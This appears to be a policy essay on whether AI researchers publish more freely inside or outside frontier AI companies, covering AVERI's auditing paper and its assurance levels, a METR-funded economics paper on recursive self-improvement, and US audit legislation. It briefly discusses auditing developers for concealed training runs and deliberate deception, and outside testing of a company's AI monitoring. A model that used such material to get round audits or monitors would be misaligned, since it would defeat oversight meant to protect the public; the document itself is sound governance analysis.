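Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff without keeping the power to block a whole paper. Dean Ball won similar freedom for his personal writing while on OpenAI's payroll. Both had enough standing to refuse a worse offer. These cases suggest that a company can share secrets with authors without controlling their conclusions, whether or not it employs them, but may not agree to this unless they can turn down the deal.

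An employee's manager also controls the work before there is a draft. Outsiders face a milder version of this control when the company sets the scope of their research and decides whether to invite them back. METR has donor funding and does not depend on OpenAI's money, but it still needs OpenAI to give it access to training records.

Companies could most easily give up the ban on disclosing redactions, since an author can say that something is missing without revealing a secret. Agreeing on a fixed list of grounds for redaction before anyone knows the results helps more, because "sensitive information" can cover almost anything, unlike "customer data". Policy researchers also need a deadline shorter than the ten weeks that METR and Redwood's summary took.

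The right to publish what employees say is harder to win, because a company can argue that it needs to check the facts. A reasonable compromise would let the author publish an unattributed statement if two employees confirmed it separately, alongside any denial from the company. That would protect readers from gossip without giving the company sole power to decide which claims are established.

Even Anthropic's terms might not protect a paper like Brundage's, because they cover findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, not proposals for a licensing law. But an author could write most of such a proposal from public information and would not need an agreement with Anthropic to publish it. An economist studying whether ChatGPT reduces hiring has a harder choice, because she may need OpenAI's private data and should not accept it until she knows who can block publication.

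## What researchers published after leaving

In a post quoted by Obsolete announcing his resignation in October 2024, Brundage predicted that the nonprofit sector would give him "more of an ability to publish freely and more independence". He also expected to have more impact there. His work since then, and Tom Cunningham's at METR, give some idea of whether leaving brings these benefits.

### What Brundage could say outside

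The clearest change is that Brundage now criticises OpenAI by name, as he did over the history of GPT-2 less than five months after he left.

Brundage spent much of 2025 setting up the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that he co-founded that year and launched in January 2026. AVERI aims to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. It develops standards and tools and plans some pilot audits, but does not want to become a large auditing firm. At the launch, Brundage told Kahn two things that an OpenAI employee could hardly have said to a reporter. He said he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" for working with outside experts, and that the current and former AI company employees who had given AVERI money "know where the bodies are buried".

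In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argued that audits make sense even to someone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than electricity or the internet, because whole industries grew up to make those safe. If AI is more dangerous than ordinary technologies, he wrote, it is "totally insane" for it to get less scrutiny. To illustrate the gap, he asked several AI systems to score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive, and published a graph of the results with a warning not to take the details seriously. A reviewer at OpenAI might reasonably have told him to cut the graph, so leaving freed him from scientific objections as well as political ones.

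### The auditing paper

AVERI's main publication so far is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 48 authors. It proposes that independent experts with secure access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

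They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the developer. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may also be running an internal version with fewer safeguards and access to its own code, or it may loosen the chatbot's filters a week later. Brundage and his co-authors call such mistakes "abstraction errors". They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how many of these errors an audit can rule out:

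| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, records of computing power, and staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
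| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

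The level describes the auditors' confidence, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic admitted later in 2026 have some of the access described at AAL-2, though OpenAI's assessments cover much narrower questions than a company-wide audit.

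The paper resembles Brundage's in-house work in subject and form, and Brundage traces it to the 2020 paper *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Like the earlier papers, the new paper is about developers as a group. For example, it mentions that at least two have had research secrets stolen but does not name them in the text.

The 2026 recommendations are much stronger, however. The 2020 recommendation was for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. The 2026 recommendations include a body that could discipline bad auditors by revoking their accreditation. Auditors would also draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors, and at AAL-4 employees could earn a bounty for reporting undisclosed computing power. OpenAI would probably have approved a general call for audits, as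 it did in 2020. An employee would have found it harder to get permission to recommend the bounties or the rule about refused access.

No author listed a frontier developer as an affiliation on the 2026 paper. One author, Steven Adler, is a former OpenAI safety researcher. Authorship did not mean agreement with every claim, so his being an author is little evidence of how his own freedom to publish changed.

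### AVERI's money and independence

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, the funder Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides more than half the money.

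Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts such credits from developers but no cash. The article only summarizes an interview, so it is weak evidence of a funding rule, but the published donor list is consistent with that rule.

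OpenAI offered Brundage several kinds of support when he left. AVERI's rule excludes one of them, cash, which is the most likely to make it dependent on the company. Credits are still worth money, and some readers will trust AVERI's work less because it takes them. But five competing companies have offered credits, and a think tank that writes about audit standards could do most of its work without any.

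The gifts from employees are harder to assess because AVERI does not name these donors or give the size of their gifts in its launch announcement. An employee of a developer may own shares in it, though a donor who pays for stricter checks on their own employer is probably not trying to protect the share price.

AVERI is more open to influence from people with a stake in auditing. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI and writes standards for it, and Brundage told Kahn that the company donated to AVERI because it sees audits as a useful way to check compliance with those standards. Fathom campaigns for laws that would create a market for independent verifiers. Employees of both helped write the auditing paper, as did employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all be hired to do audits. If AVERI concluded that audits weren't worth their cost, it would disappoint some of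 its funders and co-authors. Brundage is more independent of developers than he was before, but he also has new supporters who benefit if people accept his argument.

People also move easily between AVERI's circle and the developers. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing jobs. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper and advised AVERI, announced about five months later that he was joining OpenAI. The recommendation would not have applied to him because he was not an auditor, but a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AVERI's advisers expect to work for the companies they want audited.

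### Cunningham's work at METR

Cunningham's last major paper at OpenAI was about how people used ChatGPT. A year later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. METR provided funding for the work.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can help researchers find further improvements. Let *s* be the percentage change in the pace of new improvements that comes directly from a 1% gain in the efficiency of existing algorithms. Let *a* be the percentage gain in AI capabilities from the same improvement, and *b* the percentage rise in the pace of improvements when capabilities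 rise by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

*s* + *a* × *b* > 1.

For example, if *s* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and algorithms keep improving but at a falling growth rate. If better coding agents raise *b* to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. Growth may not keep speeding up forever, because AI could run out of data, computing power or the kinds of problem it is good at solving. AI could also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but not much at most other work, in which case the rest of the economy would not accelerate.

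Cunningham and his co-authors then used public data to estimate how close AI is to this threshold. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimated that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

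That conclusion depends on numbers that only the companies have. To set the threshold, the economists needed to know how much progress each unit of research effort had produced. If research effort had grown half as fast as they assumed, each unit would have produced twice as much progress. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research. Public headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The economists therefore listed figures that companies could measure and safely publish, including spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Cunningham may know some of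 OpenAI's figures from his time there, but former employees normally cannot use confidential data.

An OpenAI economist would have had trouble publishing a list of what OpenAI should disclose about its spending. But the paper's conclusion is fairly mild, and a developer accused of losing control of AI might even have welcomed it. The paper also contains little about employment, so it does not test the complaint from WIRED's sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm. A paper by Cunningham on job losses would be a better test.

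Cunningham's two papers suggest what he gained and lost by leaving. At OpenAI he had excellent data on a question that suited the company. At METR he could study the companies themselves but had to rely on outside estimates. Other researchers have begun to use the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July version, two months older than the one described here.

### Outside audits become law

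Legislators in several places took up outside audits in 2026. Brundage wanted this, but others had also promoted the idea, and he may have had little to do with the laws.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and its audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year will need an independent audit every year. SB 315 is the first US law to require this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

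Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* gives the clearest account of who shaped the audit rules. Senator John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify what the audits should cover and who could do them. The amendments drew on recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, the frontier developer Anthropic and Senate Republicans. AVERI is not listed among these sources.

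California's AB 1405 sets up a process for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and sets minimum standards for audits under state law. The bill was already before the state Senate in July 2025, six months before AVERI launched (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Another California bill, SB 813, would use independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. Fathom sponsors that bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 813*).

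There is better evidence that AVERI was involved in the federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would have the government license organisations to judge whether the largest developers have adequate plans for reducing catastrophic risk (King, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). In September, Obernolte hoped a combined AI bill would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

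*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes AVERI among the groups that praised the bill. AVERI wanted clearer auditing provisions and did not want Congress to override state laws before federal replacements were ready. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, had concerns about an earlier draft but said the sponsors had produced a stronger proposal "after substantial engagement and feedback". AVERI therefore probably commented on the draft, but Purser did not claim that it had written or changed any particular clause. Several other groups gave feedback during the same seven weeks.

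Fathom has a stronger claim to the bill's central idea. In a press release, Fathom (2026) says that it "developed and championed" independent verification for AI, and its sponsorship of SB 813 supports this self-description. Fathom also funds AVERI, so some of the influence may have gone from Fathom to AVERI.

Neither Brundage nor Adler appears to have testified on any of these bills. Written comments and private meetings often leave no public trace, so the two may have had more influence than public records show. AVERI's best-documented contribution is helping to write the first voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group it helped found. Brundage described it as only an early "bronze standard".

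Even if Brundage did influence legislators, some of that influence may come from his time at OpenAI, where he was already writing about outside audits in 2020. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), so by 2026 Brundage might have been able to argue for such a bill without leaving. He could not have known that when he resigned, and OpenAI may have been responding to pressure from people like him, though there is no direct evidence that it was.

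### Miranda Bogen's objection

Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She wants to know what happens after an auditor finds a problem. In September 2026 she said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

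Suppose an auditor finds that a developer broke its own rules by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests. The auditor can publish that finding, but the developer may do nothing if customers keep buying the model and no law forbids the release. Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will pressure developers to act. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a company with a bad audit, but that only works if the company needs the insurance and cannot get it from a less strict insurer.

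Audits can change what a company does if it wants to fix the problem, as OpenAI says it did after METR and Redwood tested its monitoring. Bogen's objection applies when fixing a problem would delay a launch or cost a lot of money. Even Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, asked the sponsors to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

In a September CDT paper, Bogen and co-authors warn that companies may come to control the people who check them, and that new rules may protect established companies from competitors. They also warn that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. Brundage and his co-authors included some everyday social harms, such as the encouragement of self-harm, but did not give discrimination its own category. These problems would remain even if auditors had all the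 access and independence that AVERI recommends.

### The researchers nobody hears about

Brundage, Cunningham and Bogen are easy to find because they have prominent jobs and still speak publicly. WIRED did not name the other OpenAI economist who reportedly left partly over limits on publishing. That person may have published excellent work since, or none at all. If 20 researchers left and five became well known, anyone looking only at those five would think leaving always worked, when it had worked for a quarter of the group.

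Nobody can know what Brundage would have done had he stayed at OpenAI after October 2024. He might have written a weaker version of the auditing paper, negotiated better terms for outside evaluators, or spent two years moving between teams as the company reorganised. He co-wrote at least four substantial policy papers during his last five years there, so he would probably have published something. Since leaving, he has had to raise money and hire staff, which also takes time from writing.

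A fairer comparison would follow, for two years, everyone who was on the AGI Readiness team or in the economics unit in October 2024, including those who became obscure. It would need to compare what each person published before and after, because the people who left may already have been the keenest to publish. It would still undercount what the others achieved by staying, because much of their work would be in memos and meetings that OpenAI keeps private.
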